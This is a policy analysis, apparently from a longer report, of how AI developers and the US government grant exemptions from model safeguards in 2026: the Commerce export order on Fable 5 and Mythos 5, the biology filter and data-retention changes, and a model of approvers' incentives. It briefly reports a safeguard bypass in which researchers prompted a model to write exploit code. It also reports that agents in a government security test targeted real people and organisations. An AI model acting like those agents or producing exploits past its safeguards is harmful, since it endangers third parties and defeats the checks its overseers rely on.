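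The dispute concerned permitted uses, not misuse classifiers, but it shows how refusing a government can hurt a company. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it announced in May. The larger threat, which no private customer could have made, was to Anthropic's private business, since many big companies also work for the military.

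An Anthropic employee handling the next government request will know this history. But the company kept its two limits, at least through the first months of the dispute. That is better evidence that it is willing to refuse a powerful customer than anything it has published about biology exemptions. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect on which companies supplied the military than on what the military could do.

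### OpenAI's government cyber tier and Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI has a separate tier for government security work, called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. The terms limit it to approved users doing lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government computing environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure". Contractors and security vendors can qualify, but only for that work. They can't use the tier for their own corporate security or build it into products.

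OpenAI approves the users, while a government apparently has to vouch for any privately owned infrastructure. If a power company applied, for example, an official might confirm that its network was important, and OpenAI would then decide on access. Dividing the decision this way would be useful because an OpenAI salesperson couldn't provide the government's confirmation. However, OpenAI doesn't say which agency validates the infrastructure or what that agency checks.

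The division fails when an agency applies for its own mission, because the agency is then both the applicant and the authority best placed to judge whether the work is lawful and necessary. OpenAI bans offensive operations, malware deployment and sabotage under this tier, but some governments also employ people to attack foreign networks. If the details are secret, OpenAI may be unable to tell defence from attack. Some government bodies are exempt from OpenAI's indemnity, which also gives the company a financial reason to be careful.

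*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes the two tracks of Rosalind Biodefense, the public-health programme for OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind. On the first, OpenAI pays for access by vetted outside developers who build tools for work such as detecting outbreaks early. On the second, it gives access to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions, who can use the model to plan outbreak responses or develop diagnostics and treatments.

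The model's first users included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model in a system that screens mutant enzymes, both to develop treatments and to characterise biological threats. Characterising a threat means learning what it can do, which is a good reason for an exemption but also close to what the safeguards are meant to block.

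OpenAI seems to have chosen these partners itself. It told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach, but briefing them is weaker than getting their approval. Buntz notes that President Trump had just postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, which left OpenAI to set its own terms.

Some participants were already customers or could become customers. OpenAI had a $200 million Defense Department pilot and had deployed its models at Livermore and two other national laboratories. Free or early access could lead to larger contracts, although public-health laboratories would belong in a biodefence programme regardless of how much they spent.

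### How Anthropic chose the first Mythos users

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 partners. They received it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to the model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations to the programme. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the expansion reached more than 15 countries and followed weeks of work with government, industry and open-source software groups.

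Anthropic appears to have chosen the first partners itself. The Congressional Research Service gives Anthropic's reason for limiting the release but no criteria for choosing them. The US government was more involved by June, when Anthropic collaborated with it to release Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

Some partners had large financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as Glasswing members, and all three sell Claude through their cloud platforms. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy computing power from Microsoft. OpenAI's first group of cyber partners similarly included Nvidia and Oracle, which supply it with chips and data-centre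 capacity.

These ties don't show favouritism, since a defensive programme would have made little sense without Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run software and data centres that much of the world depends on. The choice of smaller members would be a better test of favouritism, because Anthropic had to pick them from many plausible candidates. To judge that choice, outsiders would need the selection criteria and a list of the organisations Anthropic turned down.

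Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members have access themselves, and they are also working with Anthropic to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These companies know the subject well, but they also sell the models the scale will apply to, and a lenient scale would mean fewer interruptions to those sales.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, was another early user of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using it even though its parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic was suing the department. The NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly got access through Glasswing. The White House was negotiating wider federal access at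 the same time, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

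The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | A small group of Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
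| 26 June | US organisations on a government-approved list | No customers |
| 1 July | The same list, with talks on adding more partners | The general public |

The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. The State of AI, a newsletter, reported that Lutnick said he could change the list at any time and bring back the licence requirement. For those four days, the US government had the power to approve exemptions by deciding which organisations could use the less restricted model.

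Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the Congressional Research Service still described them as lifted in mid-October. The government still had influence after the legal requirement ended. When it announced the lifting, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Since October the government has also helped review applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

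### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

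Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm found no precedent for applying it to every foreign national, as Lutnick did.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

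*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the department's best reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, so access might in time give away the technology. The essay finds this unpersuasive because export rules already exempt the compiled form of a program from the same kind of control, even though skilled engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

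Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide in that case whether it had the authority to impose them. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warned that the settlement covered only those two models and that Commerce could still act against future models from any developer.

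### How Commerce reached its decision

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other researchers could check it by running the same prompts on the models Anthropic named.

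Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls at Commerce, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that no other department had reviewed it and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a private letter to one company doesn't have to. Kessler said the risk assessment came from elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre.

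Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon had invested in Anthropic, had access to Mythos through Glasswing and earned money from selling Claude, so the shutdown cost it sales, but it also develops competing models. Whatever Amazon's motives were, its researchers' report is evidence that a company with a stake in Anthropic's success may still expose a weakness.

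Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. The suspicion is understandable, since Commerce acted by private letter and explained little. But the government lifted the order quickly, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI appears to be the unnamed developer that, in Mayer Brown's account, told the government who its first partners were, whereas officials approved Anthropic's list.

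To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so more programmers have a legitimate reason to want an exemption.

### A gatekeeper with its own uses for the model

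One reason to involve a government in approvals is that it can know things a developer can't, such as which research institute is a front for a foreign weapons programme. Much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret, for example, so Anthropic built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In early tests, the classifier separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Government officials also don't earn a commission when a customer gets access, and a government can compel evidence and prosecute a customer who lies, whereas a developer can do little more than close the account.

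Governments may have other stakes in decisions about exemptions. The NSA wanted Mythos for itself, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude. An official who reviews a request from another agency may find it hard to refuse colleagues who cite national security. Some security agencies might also prefer to leave a software flaw open so they can exploit it, while the defenders applying for access want to find and fix it.

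The June order is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, which cut off some of the NSA's own analysts. Commerce either didn't foresee that or accepted it. US agencies have different interests, and the one that controlled access in June wasn't the one that most wanted to use the model. A stronger arrangement would separate those roles by rule, so that no agency could help decide on its own access.

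A US gatekeeper also has reason to favour US organisations, because it answers to American voters. Everyone on the June list was American, and foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. But a hospital in Canada may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, and attackers who break into one can learn how to break into the other.

Accidents can also happen at government bodies. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its security tests, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026).

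The US government's role is likely to last. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the scheme less voluntary than it appears. A developer that thinks a partner is unsafe, or that officials have left out a deserving one, would be arguing with a government that can restrict its whole product. An organisation left off the list would be in an even weaker position, because neither Commerce nor Anthropic has described a way to appeal.

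## Enterprise pressure on Anthropic's safeguards

Private companies can't order a developer to shut off a model, as the US government did in June 2026, but they can decline to buy it. That summer, after customers objected to two of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic changed both at the policy level. In August it narrowed the biology filters, and in September it stopped requiring business customers to let Anthropic itself hold their conversations for 30 days.

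### What the narrower biology filter released

Anthropic knew at launch that Fable 5's biology filter was too broad. The company explained in August that refining the filter first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, and that it wanted to reach "as many of our users as possible, as quickly as possible". The wrongful blocks therefore resulted partly from the decision to launch before refining the filter.

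The retrained filter lets through everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means, what might explain a symptom or how a cell works. Healthcare professionals also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Opus 5.

The new filter rules mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. They helped researchers least, although researchers had complained the loudest. If Anthropic had simply been giving its richest biology customers what they wanted, it would probably have started with molecular design, which drug companies need. Anthropic describes the people who rewrote the rules only as "we", so it is unclear who made the final decision or whether anyone from sales took part.

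The reported 85% cut measures the fall in all biology diversions in Anthropic's own tests, whether or not the filter was right to divert them, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmless biology questions that the filter blocked before or after the change. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without a diversion, but that figure covers all subjects, so it is little help in estimating how often biologists were blocked.

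There is even less evidence about dangerous requests. If the test figure holds in ordinary use, about 850 of every 1,000 biology requests that the old filter diverted now get through. Nearly all of them are presumably harmless, because the old filter diverted almost everything. But one dangerous request among the 850 would not change the 85% figure. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. Testing the old and new Fable filters on the same set of dangerous requests would show whether the catch rate fell.

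Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Attackers can imitate any category of harmless question that a filter is trained to allow. The risk seems modest here, because it is hard to disguise weapons work as a question about a blood test, and filters still block the professional research that would make a better disguise.

The August change probably made the safeguards more precise. Anthropic spent several weeks on it and did not change the safeguards for the most sensitive fields. But the catch rate is an important omission, and Anthropic could publish it without helping attackers much.

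Anthropic promised professional biologists trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which began as an invite-only beta, offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. After August, the customers with the most money to spend on biology therefore still needed an exemption, and whoever vets them faced the pressure to approve it.

### Why regulated companies refused 30-day retention

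Anthropic introduced the retention rule when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that the rule covered all traffic on both models and that Anthropic promised not to train on the data. Many business customers had previously used zero data retention.

Anthropic wanted the records so that it could spot misuse spread over many conversations. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen access keys as another reason. Anthropic had seen attackers misuse business customers' credentials, and a thief's requests may each look ordinary.

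None of this explains why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time".

Banks, law firms and drug companies mostly accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models. If Anthropic stored their conversations, it would become another supplier trusted with sensitive data, so they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. They also objected to Anthropic's staff as reviewers, because rules govern who may read privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports of drug side effects, and these firms already have staff trained and cleared for the work. Even Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, restricted its employees'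 use of Fable 5 over the rule, according to Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale*, which cites The Verge.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related conversations without keeping them, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace its own data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal less than three months after the original rule.

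Security chiefs from large US banks had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic before OpenAI's preview, Help Net Security reports, so the preview may have affected the timing but can't explain the design. They worked through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight members took part. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said they defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

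Customers asked for the change. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, and Wells Fargo's security chief said the result was "exactly what we asked for". It is less clear who at Anthropic agreed to it. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours in talks with customers, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. Commercial staff therefore probably helped to shape the safeguard, which is normal for something customers have to install, but this doesn't show who approved the final terms.

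### What customers now hold

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep its conversations in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological weapons work and for stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. The customer chooses which of these controls to turn on, and Anthropic charges nothing for them. They don't change how the model behaves, so Fable's blocking filters stay in place.

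The main loss compared with the June rule is review by someone who doesn't work for the customer. Anthropic says human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. A bank's staff may do this better than Anthropic when the problem is a stolen key, because they can find out where an employee was that day. They are less able than Anthropic to judge whether a conversation about proteins is dangerous. A drug company has people who could judge that, but they may work alongside the person they are investigating. Anthropic's announcement contains no requirement that customers report misuse they confirm.

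The customer may also influence how far back the system can check. According to The Stack, a technology news site, customers store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic has not published the length of the monitoring window, so outsiders can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid being noticed. It also doesn't explain whether its systems can connect alerts from different customers, which matters because a thief using keys from five companies might not stand out at any one of them.

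How much these weaknesses matter depends on what each customer would have done under the June rule. A bank that refused the rule would not have sent its data to Anthropic anyway. It would have stayed on an older model or gone to a competitor, perhaps one with weaker monitoring. Automated monitoring across sessions is a better safeguard than the deletion that bank was used to. For a company that had accepted the June rule and now opts out of Anthropic's human review, the change loosens the safeguards.

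The interim arrangement is much harder to defend as precision. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. In the same announcement, it argued that checking exchanges separately and deleting them is not enough. By its own reasoning, it temporarily accepted weaker detection so that these customers could start using the models. The risk was probably small, since large regulated firms are easy to identify and Fable's filters kept running, but Anthropic still traded some safety for sales and customers' privacy.

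Anthropic also decides who qualifies. Anthropic's application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access and refers questions to the customer's account team. Anthropic doesn't identify who at the company decides.

### A simple model of the approver's incentive

Approvers under commercial pressure can drift towards approving exemptions without being dishonest. Suppose an approver gains B if an approval goes well and loses L if the customer misuses the model. If the chance of misuse is p, approving is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, while refusing is worth zero. The approver therefore does better by approving whenever p is below B/(B + L).

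The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for real customers. The last column applies each limit to an applicant with a 0.1% chance of misuse.

| Gain from approval (B) | Loss the approver counts (L) | Highest acceptable chance of misuse | Decision at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $99 million | 1% | Approve |
| $1 million | $9,999 million | 0.01% | Refuse |
| $100 million | $9,999 million | About 1% | Approve |

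The first two rows differ only in how much of the damage the approver counts. A company might count lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its share price. Most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people who have no dealings with the company, and an approver who leaves them out will accept a risk 100 times higher than one who counts them. At a 0.1% chance of misuse, the approver in the first row expects to gain about $900,000 on average. The same approval would lose about $9 million on average if the approver counted the larger loss.

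The third row shows that even an approver who counts the whole loss will accept about 100 times as much risk when a customer brings in 100 times the revenue. A gain of $1 million is plausible for Anthropic, since PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put the number of customers paying more than $1 million a year at over 1,000 in June. But B should include only the revenue that depends on the exemption, which is usually less than the contract's full value.

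People who vote on exemptions can have personal incentives to accept more risk than the company would. If a salesperson with a vote would earn a $50,000 commission from an approval and expected to lose $450,000 in future pay if it went wrong, their limit on acceptable risk would be 10%. That difference in incentives is the best argument for keeping people on commission out of the decision, even at a company whose executives take catastrophe seriously.

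The model also helps distinguish making a safeguard more precise from weakening it. Someone asking about a blood test poses almost no risk, so unblocking the question makes sense however little Anthropic earns from it. Weakening the monitoring, by contrast, raises the chance that misuse goes unnoticed in exchange for revenue from customers who would otherwise stay away.

The model's most important omission is the public benefit of legitimate work. Suppose an approval is worth $1 million to the company and another $99 million to patients who get a treatment sooner. With the larger loss, counting both benefits raises the limit from 0.01% to about 1%. An approver who counts all of the harm but none of the public benefit would refuse work that society should allow. The error would be worst for university laboratories and charities, which pay little and may do much good.

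Nobody knows p, and an approver who wants to say yes can usually find a reason to guess low. Real approvers also have options between yes and no, such as a narrower exemption or closer monitoring. A refusal may achieve little if the applicant can get the same help from another developer. People also don't decide purely on gains and losses. Some would refuse a suspicious applicant however much it offered to pay, and a company that fears ruin may be more cautious than it would be if it considered only the average outcome.

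### The stock-market listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it made both changes. On 1 June, eight days before it launched Fable 5, it announced that it had confidentially submitted draft registration papers. It filed them publicly on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

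By then, the retention rule had become a matter for investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention problem in the filing, and lists it among several reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. Revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had committed to spending billions on computing power, while its customers could leave at any time. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to listen when banks complain.

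Investors may also treat safeguards as a cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models.

The timing is only weak evidence that the listing caused either change. Anthropic would have wanted regulated customers in any year, and PitchBook estimates that businesses already supplied about 80% of its revenue. But two banks had an interest in both the listing and the retention terms. When it filed its papers, Anthropic (2026) named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the banks that would supply the prospectus. Both banks' security chiefs belong to the industry group that helped design the new safeguards, although Anthropic has not said which eight members took part. Banks this size keep their security and share-selling departments well apart, and there is no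 sign that either influenced the other.

Anthropic's legal form gives its leaders some protection from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Executives who turn down revenue for safety reasons therefore have a legal justification and don't need to fear an ordinary shareholder revolt, but these arrangements don't protect a reviewer from the executives.

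There is no public evidence that anyone who approves exemptions at Anthropic has a sales target or earns a commission, but how the company pays these staff is unknown. Since the listing, employees' shares have had a public price every trading day. The senior people who make policy-level decisions probably own the most shares.

### The release pause of November 2026

The best evidence that Anthropic will put safeguards ahead of revenue came eleven days after the listing. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the announcement, which described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some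 launches.

Amodei separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. In many headlines, this delay was confused with the release pause. The training delay gives Anthropic time to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). The release pause is more directly relevant to exemptions because it concerns the same classifiers that exemptions switch off.

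Both decisions are costly for Anthropic, which earns nothing from a model it can't sell while competitors sell theirs. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The pause went further in one respect than Anthropic's June decision on biology, because the company held the models back instead of launching on schedule with a blunt filter and refining it later, as it did in June.

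After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened that morning. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the announcement, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may also have moved the price. Still, it suggests that showing caution publicly need not hurt the company's value.

Amodei's own theory predicts this. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that competition can also encourage responsible practices, because they attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. If responsible practices do bring these benefits, the simple model omits a gain from refusing exemptions.

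That gain depends on people hearing about the refusal. A paused launch makes headlines, and Anthropic needed good ones at the time, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. When a reviewer turns down a drug company's application, hardly anyone outside the two companies learns of it, so the reviewer gets an unhappy customer and no public credit. The pause is good evidence of how Anthropic's leaders handle a large and visible decision, but weaker evidence of how its staff handle routine ones.

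Mowshowitz (2026) is more sceptical about Anthropic's general record. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* responds that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions. The two changes to Fable 5 fit that description fairly well. Anthropic kept professional biology blocked while customers complained, and it exempted eligible customers from data retention before the replacement was ready.

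The pause does not affect exemptions for models already on sale. It may make exemptions more valuable, because Amodei described a pause in general release, which leaves room for restricted releases to vetted customers. If Anthropic makes such releases, a company that wants a new model early will have to apply for trusted access, and the staff who review applications will face demand that a public launch would otherwise have met.

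## Who can overrule or review an approval

The staff who decide on exemptions work under people who could, in principle, overrule them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, those people mostly see summaries of the safeguards and would learn of a single bad approval only if someone told them. The table shows what each body can see and do. Its middle column is partly inferred, because neither company has published a rule requiring ordinary approvals to go to these bodies.

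| Body | What it probably sees of exemptions | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Major contracts, the vetting system, staff complaints | Approve or block deployments |
| Anthropic's chief executive | A summary in each Risk Report | Make the final decision, jointly with the officer |
| Anthropic's board | The same summary, plus quarterly updates on suspected breaches of policy | Approve policy changes and, presumably, overrule management |
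| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same summary, plus briefings | Require an outside review, but not block an approval |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The criteria, as part of a model's safeguards | Advise |
| OpenAI's leadership | The group's advice | Make the final decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Summaries, plus any report it asks for | Require changes or halt a release |

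### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic executive who carries out the company's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the officer approves deployments based on risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy and settles questions about its meaning.

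The officer is the most likely of everyone above the approver to see an individual exemption. An agreement that lets up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company use Claude without biology filters looks like a major contract, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the officer reviewed it. An exemption for 20 researchers probably wouldn't reach the officer.

The contract check also does not assess whether an exemption is wise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version), Anthropic promised to maintain or improve a set of protections that included access controls for exempt users. A contract would be consistent with that promise as long as someone had vetted the customer, even if too leniently.

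In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If Kaplan still holds it, the officer has a founder's stake in a listed company that earns money from exempt customers. A sales executive would struggle to put pressure on a founder, but that seniority doesn't remove the officer's own interest in the company's revenue.

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised to watch for changes that could weaken its safety case, such as lasting changes to its safeguards or differences between its products. If the company learned of a meaningful change that could materially affect the case, the officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The officer would consider the same factors before Anthropic offered a model through a new kind of product or a significantly new form of access.

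The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic learns of a problem, so it did not help during the eleven months when its contractor platforms ran without biology filters. Anthropic's monitoring for leaked credentials from exempt organisations could reveal a stolen key, but not a customer that Anthropic should never have approved. A jump in the number of exempt users might also count as a meaningful change, but Anthropic reserved that decision for itself.

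It is unclear whether this commitment still applies. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the governance section of the July version contains no 30-day deadline. Anthropic now commits either to keep its practices in line with each Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, which may be six months away. Anthropic once had 30 days to correct a weakened safeguard. If that deadline has lapsed, it could take much longer to disclose one, although it may still fix the problem quickly.

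The chief executive and the officer together approve each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" on whether its assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may deploy. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and its governance section doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. At this level of review, exemptions appear as totals and a description of the vetting. The chief executive could presumably reverse an individual approval or refusal, but no published rule requires anyone to report one to the chief executive.

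### How one approval could reach Anthropic's board

The board and the Trust receive each Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk other developers already create. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the detailed criteria for exemptions aren't in the published policy, so management can probably change them without a board vote.

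A single case is more likely to reach the board through a complaint. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, and promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. The available recipients are the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach involving a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

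These protections work well for an employee who sees a manager approve a customer without any vetting, but they are less useful against bad judgement. If a reviewer thinks a customer's security is too weak, but someone has checked it and recorded that they were satisfied, the approval followed the rules and there may be no breach to report. Employees can still raise safety concerns in public, because Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them. The process is for staff, so a refused customer can't use it to appeal.

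Fewer employees can now check a full Risk Report against what they know. In February Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has promised it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information is too sensitive to circulate widely. That is sensible security, but an employee who knows of an undisclosed exemption may no longer be able to tell that the report omits it. The February policy also required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft. The July version still requires comprehensive internal feedback, but it no longer requires the reviewers to be separate.

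### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the weakest financial motive to favour approvals, because its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and gave it a role in choosing the board. But the Trust doesn't approve customers, and it learns about safeguards mainly through briefings from the managers it is supposed to check.

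Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to require Anthropic to arrange an external review of a Risk Report or of particular sections. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas before April Anthropic only had to consult it.

A formal review of this kind could reveal a lot about exemptions, because the reviewer would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. It could therefore read the vetting details blacked out in the public version. Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge whether its redactions are justified, and promises not to restrict what they publish beyond protecting confidential information. However, the Trust can choose a private review, and the public might then never see the findings.

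The Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz argues that it should at least request one for the next report. The Trust's power to do so was less than four months old when the August report came out, and METR later reviewed two of the report's sections anyway. But in August Anthropic also corrected its biology rating and warned that it might have other gaps. Requesting a review of only the biology section would have been an obvious use of the power.

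Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic has to commission a full external review only when two conditions are met: the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the second condition is met. But no level of ability to help with biological weapons satisfies the first. Anthropic could therefore redact most of its account of who is exempt from the biology filters without triggering a compulsory review.

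The first condition may be close to being met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". That is probably the threshold in the policy, and Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed it. If Anthropic had judged that they had, the policy could have required it to show every section of its report to an outsider, including the one on access controls.

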